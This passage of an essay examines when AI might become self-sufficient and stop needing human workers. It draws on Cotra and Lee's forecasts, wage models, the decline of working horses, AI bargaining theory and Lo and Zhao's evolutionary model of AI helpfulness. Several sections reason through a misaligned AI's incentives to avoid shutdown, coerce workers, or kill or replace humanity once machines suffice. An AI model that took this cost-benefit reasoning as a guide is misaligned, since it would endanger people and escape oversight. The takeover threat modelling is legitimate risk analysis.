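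These estimates assume that ordinary human engineers run the expansion and that robots do not yet help to build one another, so a very capable AI might do better. They also do not establish how long the robots would last, which matters just as much. If factories make 10 million robots a year, the world can have 100 million in use if each works for ten years, but only 10 million if each works for one, because every new robot would then replace an old one.

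### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than AGI, which people define in many ways. The test is whether the AIs could keep multiplying if every human suddenly died. Besides running existing infrastructure, they would need to replace whatever wore out, expand their mines and chip factories, and find new materials when the old ones became scarce.

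An AI's self-sufficiency depends on how widely people have installed the machines it would need, as well as on what those machines can do. An AI that knew exactly how to maintain a power grid could still be unable to do so after the human crews died, if the grid's owners had bought no robots.

The test is pass or fail. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, April 2026) proposes a finer scale, based on how much an industry's output would fall if it lost its people. In farming today, output would fall by 100 percent, just as it would have in the year 1000, because tractors and combine harvesters do not plant and harvest entirely by themselves. Cotra thinks that if farmers lost their machines instead, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent. The two losses add up to much more than 100 percent because farmers and tractors each make the other more productive.

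An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce something without people, however slowly and badly. It reaches *parity* when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, though people may still be better at many important tasks. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy. Someone who wanted to win the most games per dollar would use a computer alone, because a human partner would cost money and could at best agree with the computer's every move.

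In the table below, the first row uses Cotra's description of farming and the other numbers are invented. In each row, people and machines working together produce 100 units.

| Stage | Machines alone | People alone | Effect of removing the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | under 10 | everything stops |
| Adequacy | 5 | 10 | output falls by 95% |
| Parity | 40 | 30 | output falls by 60% |
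| Supremacy | 110 | 1 | output rises by 10% |

An AI is in some sense "able to replace humans" in all of the last three rows, but the consequences for humans are very different. At adequacy, killing everyone would no longer be suicide for the AI, but it would lose so much output that recovering would take more than four years, even if output then doubled every year. An AI in no hurry would do better to wait. At parity, machines matter more than people, but this does not by itself put people in danger. The 60 units they add protect them as long as their upkeep uses less than that. At supremacy, keeping people at work reduces total output.

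Cotra counts people's food and the trouble of dealing with them as part of what it takes to keep them at work, but her scale leaves out the risk that they will switch the AI off. Suppose that people and machines together produce 100 units a year, after subtracting what it takes to keep people at work, and that an AI would give up 20 units a year to be free of that risk. It would gain by removing people once machines alone could produce more than 80 units, well before supremacy. But an AI at supremacy might have no reason to employ people and still leave them alone, unless it wanted their land or energy or feared what they might do.

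It will be hard to tell when machines first become able to run the economy without people. Nobody would hand an industry over to machines that could only just run it, so that ability would go untested. An AI would have the same difficulty, so a careful one would have reason to wait until machines were well past that point before killing everyone. This gives people some extra protection, but only from a careful AI.

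Cotra applies the scale to two industries, AI research and AI production. Production includes chips, fabs, the machines in them, power stations and everything else AI runs on. An AI that did all its own research would still need people if it could not repair an electrical transformer, so we can tell when the protection ends only from AI's progress in production.

### Ten years or fifty

In Asterisk, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and could come sooner. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He also thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

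They disagree partly about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. She also expects AIs to become good enough at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

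Lee is not sure that the profits would be so large. Replacing a fab's staff would save their wages but might not make it produce more chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the United States has too few trained people to build up its own chip industry, and Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee accepted that more fabs would be profitable and that people would work on automating them. His thought experiment is a strong argument against a scenario in which an AI suddenly kills everyone and then tries to run the fabs, but a much weaker one if the AI first waits for engineers to teach it their jobs.

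Lee's argument about repair is harder to answer. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs and low profits held them back. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all human abilities to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots.

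Denain and Rivière's estimates suggest that manufacturing alone need not take that long. Making 100 million robots at 10 million a year would take ten years, and output would probably grow, which would shorten the time. But the estimates assume that people already want to buy robots in huge numbers, which they wouldn't if the robots constantly needed repair. Lee also gives a reason his own forecast could be too slow. If robots were cheap and reliable but had poor hands, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs, so that the robots would need less of the human dexterity that is hard to copy.

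Lee also thinks that the remaining human jobs are too varied and scattered for robots to take over all of them soon. If the chain needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines cannot. Collier similarly argued that a company has much less reason to automate the manufacture of an obscure component than to automate a fab. This matters because the AI needs every link. Suppose the chain contains a thousand essential tasks, and there is a 99.9 percent chance for each that machines will be able to do it by a certain date. If those chances are independent, the chance that machines will be able to do all the tasks by then is only about 37 percent.

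Cotra's answer is, in effect, that the tasks are not independent. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because they trained on a very broad range of text. She expects physical work to go the same way. A general-purpose robot that could handle surprises in a fab could probably handle them in a mine too, so nobody would need to build a special machine for each obscure job. Figure's results in unfamiliar homes are early evidence that skills can carry over to new places, but not that they carry over between jobs as different as making beds and mining.

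Finally, Cotra and Lee disagree about whether AI would need robots like today's. Cotra thinks that extremely intelligent AIs might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which could avoid the need for fragile motors and clumsy hands. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but he thinks it might take decades. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers have built aeroplanes that outdo birds in some ways but are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch. A machine that works all day and heals itself may be similarly far off. The comparison also supports Cotra a little, because aeroplanes are useful without being able to do everything birds can.

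This last possibility is the hardest to test, since the number of humanoids in Chinese theme parks is not evidence for or against it. The two agree about what to watch for with ordinary robots. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, and that he would also look at their cost and how easy they were to repair. Shipments rose rapidly in 2026, which counts somewhat against him, but only a small share of the robots work in industrial jobs, so his doubts about reliability largely stand.

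### Newer forecasts

In November 2026, forecasts of when AI could replace people moved much earlier, but mostly for research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. She reports that Anthropic's AI improved about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as over the year before, and that automation was probably the main reason it was still improving so quickly. She estimates that each researcher may now be getting about ten times as much done as without AI.

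Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied heavily on METR's findings when they revised their forecasts for the AI Futures Project. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. This is roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones, which is close to what Cotra calls parity in AI research. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Neither forecast covers work in mines, fabs and power stations.

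Others are less sure that research will speed up so much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. His median date for full automation is 2040. If that includes physical work, it falls between Cotra's forecast and Lee's. By 2027 he expects AI to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and to control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

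Faster research could still bring self-sufficiency closer. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI risk, that she expected AI to beat the best human experts at any remote job by the early 2030s. She thought such AIs could use human labour to build robots and might run their own production chain within a year or two, though she was very uncertain how hard this would be. Adding that delay to the AI Futures Project's dates would put self-sufficiency at around 2029 or 2030. That looks early for a chain run by humanoids, because Denain and Rivière think even a massive expansion starting at the end of 2027 would spend most of 2028 building factories. The earlier dates would be more believable if AI could speed up construction enormously or find one of Cotra's stranger technologies.

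Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. An AI could take over while it still needed people to mine quartz and repair cables. It would then have good reason to keep those workers alive, but they might have no say in what they did.

### How many people an AI would need

How far an AI's need for people protects humanity depends on when it stops needing anyone and on how many people it needs until then. The number may matter more to most of us. Nobody has counted the people it takes to keep today's AIs running. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee agreed, although he had said earlier that he did not know whether the tasks robots could not do would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

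Even tens of millions of workers would be a small part of humanity. Forty million, for example, is half a percent of eight billion people. If each worker needed nine others to grow food, teach children, treat the sick and so on, the AI would have a reason to keep 400 million people, or 5 percent. If it needed only ten thousand workers, it would have a reason to keep 100,000 people, about one in every 80,000.

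An AI's need for some people can protect others as well. It could hardly kill 95 percent of humanity without the rest noticing, and the survivors might refuse to work or sabotage the machines. It would also be very hard to separate the workers the AI needed from everyone else, because their jobs are spread across the world and their food, medicine and spare parts come from businesses that depend on many other people. If the AI needed only ten thousand workers, separating them would be much easier, because it could move them to a few sites, stock those sites with supplies and watch everyone closely.

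The number of workers AI needs could become small long before it reached zero. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and employ people for the rest. If that happened across the whole chain, its workforce would fall from 40 million to between 400,000 and 2 million. Even if he is right that self-sufficiency is fifty years away, most people could lose this protection much sooner. But he also expects production to grow, and the number of workers falls only if automation outpaces that growth. If the chain became a hundred times larger and people still did 1 percent of the work, it would need 40 million of them again.

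Building the replacements would not take many people either. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 40,000 construction workers, then 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. The total would be higher because these figures leave out the people who make the reducers, motors and other parts. Even so, a fairly small workforce could build one robot for each person in Cotra's guess within a few years.

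The kind of worker an AI needs matters too. Cotra asked Lee about an AI that had all the necessary knowledge but too few robots, and directed unskilled people through earpieces while watching through cameras on their heads. Lee thought this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he said it would take tens of millions of people and hoped they would not accept it. Today's fab engineers are hard to replace because of what they know, but the AI could replace any of these unskilled workers with anyone who had two working hands.

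Cotra thinks an AI takeover would be much easier to imagine if the number of workers AI needs fell to thousands or hundreds, because the AI could coerce that many people or recruit willing helpers.

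## Trade, wages and the replacement of horses

An AI that could manage without human workers might still employ them. Two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything, so some people conclude that humans would always have something to sell, however capable machines became.

### Comparative advantage

The principle is called comparative advantage, and the English economist David Ricardo made it famous in 1817. Someone has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less other work to do it than the other party would. For example, an AI might have one robot that can make 10 machine parts or carry out 5 inspections in a day, while a person can make 1 part or carry out 1 inspection. The robot is far better at both jobs, but each inspection takes time in which it could have made 2 parts, while the person gives up only 1 part. The person therefore has a comparative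 advantage in inspections.

If the AI needs one inspection a day, it can do the inspection itself or pay the person, say, 1.5 parts to do it.

| | AI has | Person has | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 8 parts | 1 part | 9 parts |
| Person inspects for 1.5 parts | 8.5 parts | 1.5 parts | 10 parts |

Any wage between 1 and 2 parts leaves both better off. This would still be true if the robot became a thousand times faster at both jobs, because it could still make 2 parts in the time it takes to do one inspection.

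Ricardo compared England and Portugal and assumed that both would go on existing. He did not ask whether Portugal would get more cloth if it emptied England and put the land to another use, but an AI might well ask the same about a person. The person's inspection is worth 2 parts a day to the AI, but he needs food, water, warmth and somewhere to live. If the land and energy that support him could run extra robots that made 3 parts a day, the AI would gain 1 part a day by replacing him, even though he would still have his comparative advantage and hiring him would still be better than leaving him idle.

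He could also starve in a peaceful market. Robot owners would pay up to 3 parts a day for the resources that keep him alive, but he could earn at most 2. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, yet wages can still be too low to buy enough food, as Barnett (2025) explains in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*.

### Workers that can be copied

Barnett's argument that wages could really fall this far starts from a standard model of the economy. Output *Y* depends on labour *L*, equipment *K* and the level of technology *A*:

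*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b*. Since *a* is less than one, this wage falls as the number of workers rises. If AI can do any job, each copy is in effect another worker, and companies can copy software much faster than they can build railways.

Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.3, and land, which is in fixed supply, accounts for the other 0.2. Ten times as many workers with the same total amount of equipment would cut wages by 68 percent. If companies also built ten times as much equipment, wages would still fall by 37 percent because the amount of land would stay the same. Increasing both workers and equipment a thousandfold would cut wages by 75 percent unless technology became about four times as productive.

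Technology has more than made up for population growth since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it could do so for many years after AGI, but he doubts that it can improve forever. Growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the long run, he expects scarce land and energy to push wages down to the cost of sustaining the cheapest worker. When all workers were human, wages could not stay below subsistence, because people would starve and labour would become scarce again. AIs would remove this floor if they needed less energy than people do. In January 2025 Barnett guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

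Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. In his model, AGI can do any job if it has enough computing power, and a person's wage equals what the computing power needed to replace them could earn elsewhere. He finds that average wages would stay above their level before AGI, but human work would become a tiny part of the economy. He cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that all computers together might eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply less than 10^-26 of the total.

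Restrepo also explains why people and AIs would not settle into separate jobs the way countries might in Ricardo's theory of trade. Some work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. A fixed number of people can do only a fixed amount of it, so AIs would have to do it too. Human workers would then add a little to what the machines already produced, but nothing would depend on them.

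Barnett and Restrepo reach different conclusions about wages mainly because Barnett assumes a fixed supply of land and Restrepo does not. If computing power can grow without limit and food stays cheap, a person can live on the value of the computing power his work saves, but he may not be able to if data centres and farms compete for the same land and electricity. An AI deciding whether to keep people would have to consider what else it could do with the land and electricity they need, so Barnett's assumption is more relevant here.

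### Working horses

Horses are the usual example of workers who lost their jobs to machines and never found others. *You are not a horse* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht in Economic Forces, reports that the American horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, then fell to roughly 3 million farm horses and mules by 1960.

These figures do not all count the same animals. A US Department of Agriculture (USDA) table for 1840 to 1920 covers horses both on and off farms. The last figure leaves out animals in towns and mines, and USDA's *Horses and Mules* puts the number on farms in 1959 at 2,955,256. The 27.3 million seems to include mules and town animals, because farm horses and mules together peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). The number of farm horses and mules fell 89 percent from 1918 to 1959, about the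 same as the mismatched figures suggest.

Before 1920, the number of horses and mules in the United States had grown with the population, even as railways spread across the country. There were about 17 million Americans in 1840 and 106 million in 1920, with roughly one horse or mule for every four people at both dates. Steam trains did quickly destroy some horses' jobs. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, but by 1833, after the railway opened, there was only one. But trains also brought far more goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to take them the rest of the way, which made horses more valuable for that work. In England the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

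It took decades for petrol engines to take over nearly all of those jobs. The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, in 1924, was the first that could, and one of the first that could power the equipment it towed. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, let tractors haul loads between scattered fields. Olmstead and Rhode used census figures to show how gradually farms switched to tractors.

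| Share of US farms with | 1940 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules only | 53.0% | 30.5% | 17.4% |
| Both animals and tractors | 18.6% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Tractors only | 4.5% | 23.2% | 37.6% |
| Neither | 23.9% | 22.6% | 24.7% |

The tractors' shortcomings were only one reason for the delay. Another was that horses became cheaper as tractors spread. After adjusting for inflation, a grown horse in 1925 was worth less than half what it was in 1915. Tractors also helped to lower crop prices, which made horses cheaper to feed. So for years, a farmer comparing the two might have found little difference. In the South, horses lost value even before many tractors arrived, because northern farms and cities no longer wanted theirs. Some Californian tractor dealers accepted horses as partial payment and shipped them to southern buyers.

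But cheap horses discouraged breeding. Olmstead and Rhode found that a permanent 10 percent fall in the price of a grown horse, relative to the cost of raising a foal, reduced the number of foals per horse by about 7 to 9 percent. By 1931 the Department of Agriculture was warning that breeders were producing only half the foals needed to maintain the population. The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 by 1935.

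The number of horses at work was therefore a poor guide to their future. In 1925, 84 percent of American farms had horses or mules and only 7 percent had a tractor. But by the middle of the decade, animals made up only about 15 to 30 percent of the pulling power that farmers were adding. If AIs replaced people in the same way, employment might look healthy for years after most new investment had moved to machines. We should watch what companies and AIs are building as well as how many people they employ.

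The land needed to feed horses also mattered. Each farm horse needed about three acres of crops a year, and at the peak in 1915 Americans used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules. Those on farms ate the crops from about 22 percent of all harvested cropland and grazed another 80 million acres of pasture. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres of crops. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and most of the pasture for cattle.

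Most farmers did not kill the horses they no longer needed. In 1940, about 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, and the share stayed below half even at its later peak. Olmstead and Rhode attribute this partly to farmers' affection for their horses, but that affection did not lead anyone to breed replacements. An AI that controlled farmland and housing could similarly shrink the human population without killing anyone, by leaving people too little to raise children on.

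The number of horses has since recovered somewhat. A 1999 survey counted 5.3 million in the United States, almost all for recreation. People keep this many because they enjoy them, and an AI indifferent to humans would have no such reason to keep humans.

### Are people like horses?

Tractors replaced most horses even though the two were what economists call imperfect substitutes, meaning that tractors were not equally superior at every task. A horse could weed between rows when a tractor could not, and it could graze, heal and produce its own replacement. These advantages kept horses in use for a few more decades, but did not save most of them once their work was worth less than their upkeep. This history counts against a common objection to comparing people with horses, which is that AI will not be equally superior at everything, so people can move to work where its advantage is smaller.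 For example, if one AI can do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists, people can leave programming to AI and become economists.

A better argument is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology such as tractors. For two centuries, better tools have made human work more valuable. This will continue to help people only until robots can operate the same tools for less. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek therefore expects wages to rise until automation reaches some threshold and then suddenly collapse. If he is right, two centuries of rising wages are weak evidence that people will be safe, just as the eighty years of growth before 1920 were weak evidence that horses would be.

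Albrecht relies more on what people buy. If AI makes accounting cheaper, clients have money left over, and they may spend it in restaurants or on therapy, where people still work. Spending has shifted this way before. Americans spent most of their money on goods in 1929 and now spend about two thirds of it on services, which pay a larger share of their income to workers. Albrecht writes that horses "had no equivalent destination". Demand for human work would disappear completely only if no product involved a person at any stage. Even if AI replaced workers in 85 percent of the economy, and human work accounted for only 30 percent of spending on the rest, workers would still receive 4.5 percent of all income.

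Whether 4.5 percent is enough depends on growth. It would be a disaster for anyone who lives on wages if the economy stayed the size it is today, but in an economy a hundred times that size, it would be four and a half times everything the world now produces.

People may also pay extra because a person did the work. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects many workers to move into a "relational sector", where the human is part of what the customer wants. Albrecht describes an experiment in which buyers learned that nobody else could buy an identical artwork. This raised the value they put on human-made art by 44 percent, but that of AI-made art by only 21 percent.

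The economist Philip Trammell doubts that such preferences will keep labour's share of income high, because machines would also invent new goods for people to buy. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he accepts that if machines only made more of the same few goods, people would eventually tire of them, and even those with only a mild taste for concerts would shift their spending towards musicians. But new goods can draw spending away from old ones that people still like. Original Coca-Cola's share of American soft-drink sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today because companies kept inventing other drinks. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and end up spending nearly everything on songs, because nobody there had heard of cars or smartphones.

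Trammell adds that enjoying human work takes time. Someone at a concert cannot also be enjoying more exciting entertainment made by AI, so people might eventually turn down even free concert tickets. He predicts that workers will get a smaller share of income, but he thinks their wages could still rise. He also considers it possible that wages will fall to zero.

Nearly everyone in this dispute assumes that people are still the customers. *Don't write off human labor yet* explicitly lists this as a condition for human work to last, requiring that human preferences, not machines' preferences, determine what the market demands. The condition would fail if a misaligned AI controlled most spending. An AI that wanted only paperclips, for example, would not pay extra for a human violinist.

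The other hope is that people will own the machines. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but think most people will be much better off because they will have other income, such as investment returns. This is a real difference from horses, which owned nothing. But shares and title deeds are valuable only while somebody enforces them. If a misaligned AI were strong enough to ignore the courts, people might own a great deal on paper and still be no safer than the horses were.

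### Trade or seizure

An AI that could take what people have might still prefer to bargain for it. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an AI that wants paperclips, cares nothing for people and needs zinc that they own. The AI will buy the zinc if people can punish theft severely enough and would find it worthwhile to do so. If they cannot punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, it will take only part of the zinc so that they stay. If they can neither punish it nor leave, what it does depends on how patient it is.

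A patient AI does better by taxing people than by robbing them, because people who have lost everything will produce little more zinc. For example, robbery might yield 100 units in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while taxation yields 40 every year. The AI would then tax people if it valued next year's zinc at least two thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be very patient, and therefore to rule as a "rational autocrat" that does not destroy its source of wealth. He concludes that an AI would prey on people without restraint only if it were short-sighted and they had no effective sanctions against it and no way to escape.

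This is reassuring only if people remain the best source of zinc. Thompson bases that assumption on comparative advantage. He argues that a powerful AI would have better uses for its computing power than mundane work like making zinc, so it would leave this work to people. But an AI that could build more machines could give them the land and energy that people use. In the example, a third choice would be for the AI to seize everything, spend the first year's takings on machines and then get 50 units a year from them. The table shows the total value of each choice, depending on how much the AI values a unit next year compared with one now.

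| Value of next year's unit | Tax people | Rob people | Replace people | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 | 110 | 50 | Rob |
| 0.70 | 133 | 123 | 117 | Tax |
| 0.95 | 800 | 290 | 950 | Replace |

Patience makes the AI less likely to rob people, but also more willing to invest in replacing them. With these numbers, taxing people is the AI's best choice only if it values a unit received next year at between about 0.67 and 0.8 of a unit today. The very patient AI that Thompson considers likely would replace them. The other protections he describes also weaken when an AI can replace human work. People could not expect a rival AI to welcome them if it had no use for their work either, and a threat to stop mining zinc would not deter an AI with its own mines.

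Thompson briefly considers an AI that is self-sufficient and wants nothing people have. He suggests that it would have little reason to steal and that people could pay it to limit harms such as pollution. But they would have to pay with something it wanted. If it needed neither their work nor their goods, they might have only their land and energy to offer, which they need to live.

People could still bargain if they could harm the AI in a war. If they hold resources worth 100 units and the AI would lose 20 units in taking them by force, it would gain 80 by fighting. It should therefore accept any reliable settlement that leaves people with less than 20. Both sides could be better off with such a deal than with a war. But the damage people could do limits how much they could keep, regardless of how much they need. At the population density of Bangladesh, one of the most crowded countries,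 eight billion people would occupy about 4 percent of the Earth's land. If the AI would lose less in a war than that land was worth to it, even a perfectly rational bargain might not leave enough room for everyone.

The AI would probably lose less from a war as it grew stronger. An AI that depended on human power-station crews would lose a great deal by fighting them, while one with its own well-defended power stations around the world might lose very little. The AI could therefore come to gain from breaking a settlement that was fair when people signed it, as Bengio and colleagues expect. People could foresee this and might decide to fight while they still had a chance, which would give the AI a reason to attack first.

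To prevent this, a settlement would have to ensure that the AI still had much to lose by breaking it, even after the AI became stronger. People might, for example, keep control of a device that would destroy something the AI valued if it broke the agreement. The device would protect them only until the AI found a way to disable it or built a spare of whatever the device would destroy.

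## A formal model of AI that relies on human help

The AIs in the arguments so far make plans and work out whether people are worth keeping. But AIs could also come to help people without planning anything, if those that help leave more copies than those that don't. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao modeled this possibility mathematically. They start from Butler's hope that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on human help, and ask when natural selection among AIs would fulfill it.

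They conclude that dependence is not enough. People must also practise *targeting*, which means helping only the AIs that have behaved well, and the AIs must not be too good at repairing themselves.

### Why selection can favour insurance

The reasoning comes from an older model of animal behaviour. Brennan and Lo's *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012) describes hypothetical animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. The weather is sunny in 75 percent of generations. In sunshine, a valley nest produces three young and a plateau nest none. In rain, the valley floods, so a valley nest produces none and a plateau nest three. Each lineage inherits a fixed probability of choosing the valley.

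An animal will have the most young on average if it always chooses the valley. In one simulation, a lineage that did so grew from 10 animals to almost 16 million in 13 generations. It rained in the 14th, and the whole lineage died out. A lineage that chose the valley 75 percent of the time had only about 31,000 members in the 13th generation, but 174 million by the 25th.

The cautious lineage eventually becomes the largest because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A population that grows by half and then shrinks by half ends up 25 percent smaller, even though the two changes average out to zero. We therefore compare lineages by averaging the logarithms of their growth factors, which turns multiplication into addition. The last column of this table converts that average back into ordinary growth.

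| Chance of choosing the valley | Growth in sun | Growth in rain | Average young per animal | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ×1.5 | ×1.5 | 1.50 | ×1.50 |
| 75% | ×2.25 | ×0.75 | 1.88 | ×1.71 |
| 90% | ×2.7 | ×0.3 | 2.10 | ×1.56 |
| 100% | ×3 | ×0 | 2.25 | ×0 |

Plateau nests reduce the average number of young but save the lineage when it rains. This works only because rain falls on every animal at once. If it fell on each animal independently, some valley nests would survive in every generation, and Brennan and Lo show that the lineage that always chose the valley would do best.

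### Helping people or making copies

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems take the place of the animals. An individual is the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a standard model. A lineage is a group of these copies with the same inherited behaviour, such as a company's family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year.

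In a normal generation, each copy of the AI earns enough to pay for several new ones. It can spend all its earnings on copying itself, or spend some of them on helping people, for example through public-health work. Occasionally a shock hits the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in software that all the copies share, a failure of the energy supply or a coordinated shutdown. The lineage then survives only if people restore it or it can restore itself.

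The model uses these symbols:

- *p* is the chance of a shock in any AI generation.
- *c* is the fraction of its normal growth that a copy gives up by helping people.
- *m* is the number of copies that a self-directed copy, one that does not help, leaves in a normal generation.
- *hH* is the number of copies that human help adds, after a shock, for each copy that people choose to restore.
- *hA* is the number of copies that the lineage's own self-repair provides for each copy hit by a shock.
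- *s* is the accuracy of targeting. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.
- *r* = 2*s* − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities. It is 0 if people choose at random and 1 if their targeting is perfect.
- *f* is the helpful share, the fraction of a lineage's copies that help people in a given generation.

The average numbers of copies left are then:

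| | Normal generation | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | *m*(1 − *c*) | *s* × *hH* + *hA* |
| Self-directed copy | *m* | (1 − *s*) × *hH* + *hA* |

Suppose first that targeting is perfect and the lineage cannot repair itself. It multiplies by *f* × *hH* in a shock and by *m*(1 − *fc*) in a normal generation, so its average log growth is

*p* log(*f* × *hH*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *fc*)).

Increasing *f* slightly raises this average by *p*/*f* per unit of *f* through better recovery and lowers it by (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *fc*) through slower normal growth. The two effects balance when *f* = *p*/*c*. The lineage then gives up a fraction *fc* = *p* of its normal growth, so if shocks happen in 2 percent of generations, it gives up 2 percent of its normal growth to recover better from them.

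With imperfect targeting and some self-repair, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours a helpful share of

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*hA*/*hH*)/*r*.

The share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if the result is above 1. The term containing 1 − *s* is subtracted because some human help goes to copies that did nothing to earn it. The term containing *hA*/*hH* is subtracted because self-repair makes human help less valuable.

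If *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, shocks come once in 50 generations and helping uses up a tenth of a copy's growth. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, the helpful share is 0.02/0.10 = 0.20. The share falls to 0.20 − 0.98 × 0.10, or about 0.10, if self-repair is a tenth as good as human help, and to zero if self-repair is about a fifth as good. The next table adds results for less accurate targeting.

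| Accuracy of targeting, *s* | No self-repair | Self-repair 5% of human help | Self-repair 10% | Self-repair 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0 |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In these examples, the incentive to help ends long before the AI can replace human help. When self-repair is a fifth as good as human help, a helpful copy still leaves about six times as many survivors after a shock as a self-directed one. But shocks happen in only 2 percent of generations, which is too rare to make up for the helpful copy's slower growth in the rest.

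The incentive can last longer. With perfect targeting, it lasts until *hA*/*hH* reaches *p*/((1 − *p*)*c*). If helping used up 1 percent of a copy's growth instead of 10 percent, this limit would be about 2, so selection would favour some help until self-repair was about twice as good as human help. Whether the protection ends before or after people become replaceable therefore depends on how much growth an AI gives up by helping them.

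The bottom row of the table is more damaging to Butler's argument. Selection there still favours no help at all, even though the AI may be unable to recover without people and they restore the right copies 85 percent of the time. If people chose at random, the share would be zero for any values of *p* and *c*. A healthy human population benefits every lineage, including those that did nothing for it, so a helpful lineage loses something by helping and gains no advantage over its competitors. A single planning AI in control of everything would not have this problem.

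People could also reward helpful AIs in normal times with data, hardware or money. Lo and Zhao find that if the expected extra reward for helping is at least as large as the growth an AI loses by helping, selection favours full helpfulness, however good the AI is at repairing itself. With perfect targeting and *c* = 0.10, the reward would have to equal a tenth of a copy's normal growth. This is the model's most hopeful result, but it requires people to keep owning things that help AIs multiply. An AI with its own mines and chip plants might not need those things.

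### How the incentive can disappear

So far self-repair has required no investment. Lo and Zhao also consider a lineage that can invest part of its earnings in self-repair instead of helping people. Self-repair and helping both protect the lineage against shocks, so selection favours whichever gives more protection for each unit of growth given up. Helping gives *r* × *hH*/*c*, which is 9 units of recovery for each unit of growth if *s* = 0.95, *c* = 0.10 and *hH* = 1.

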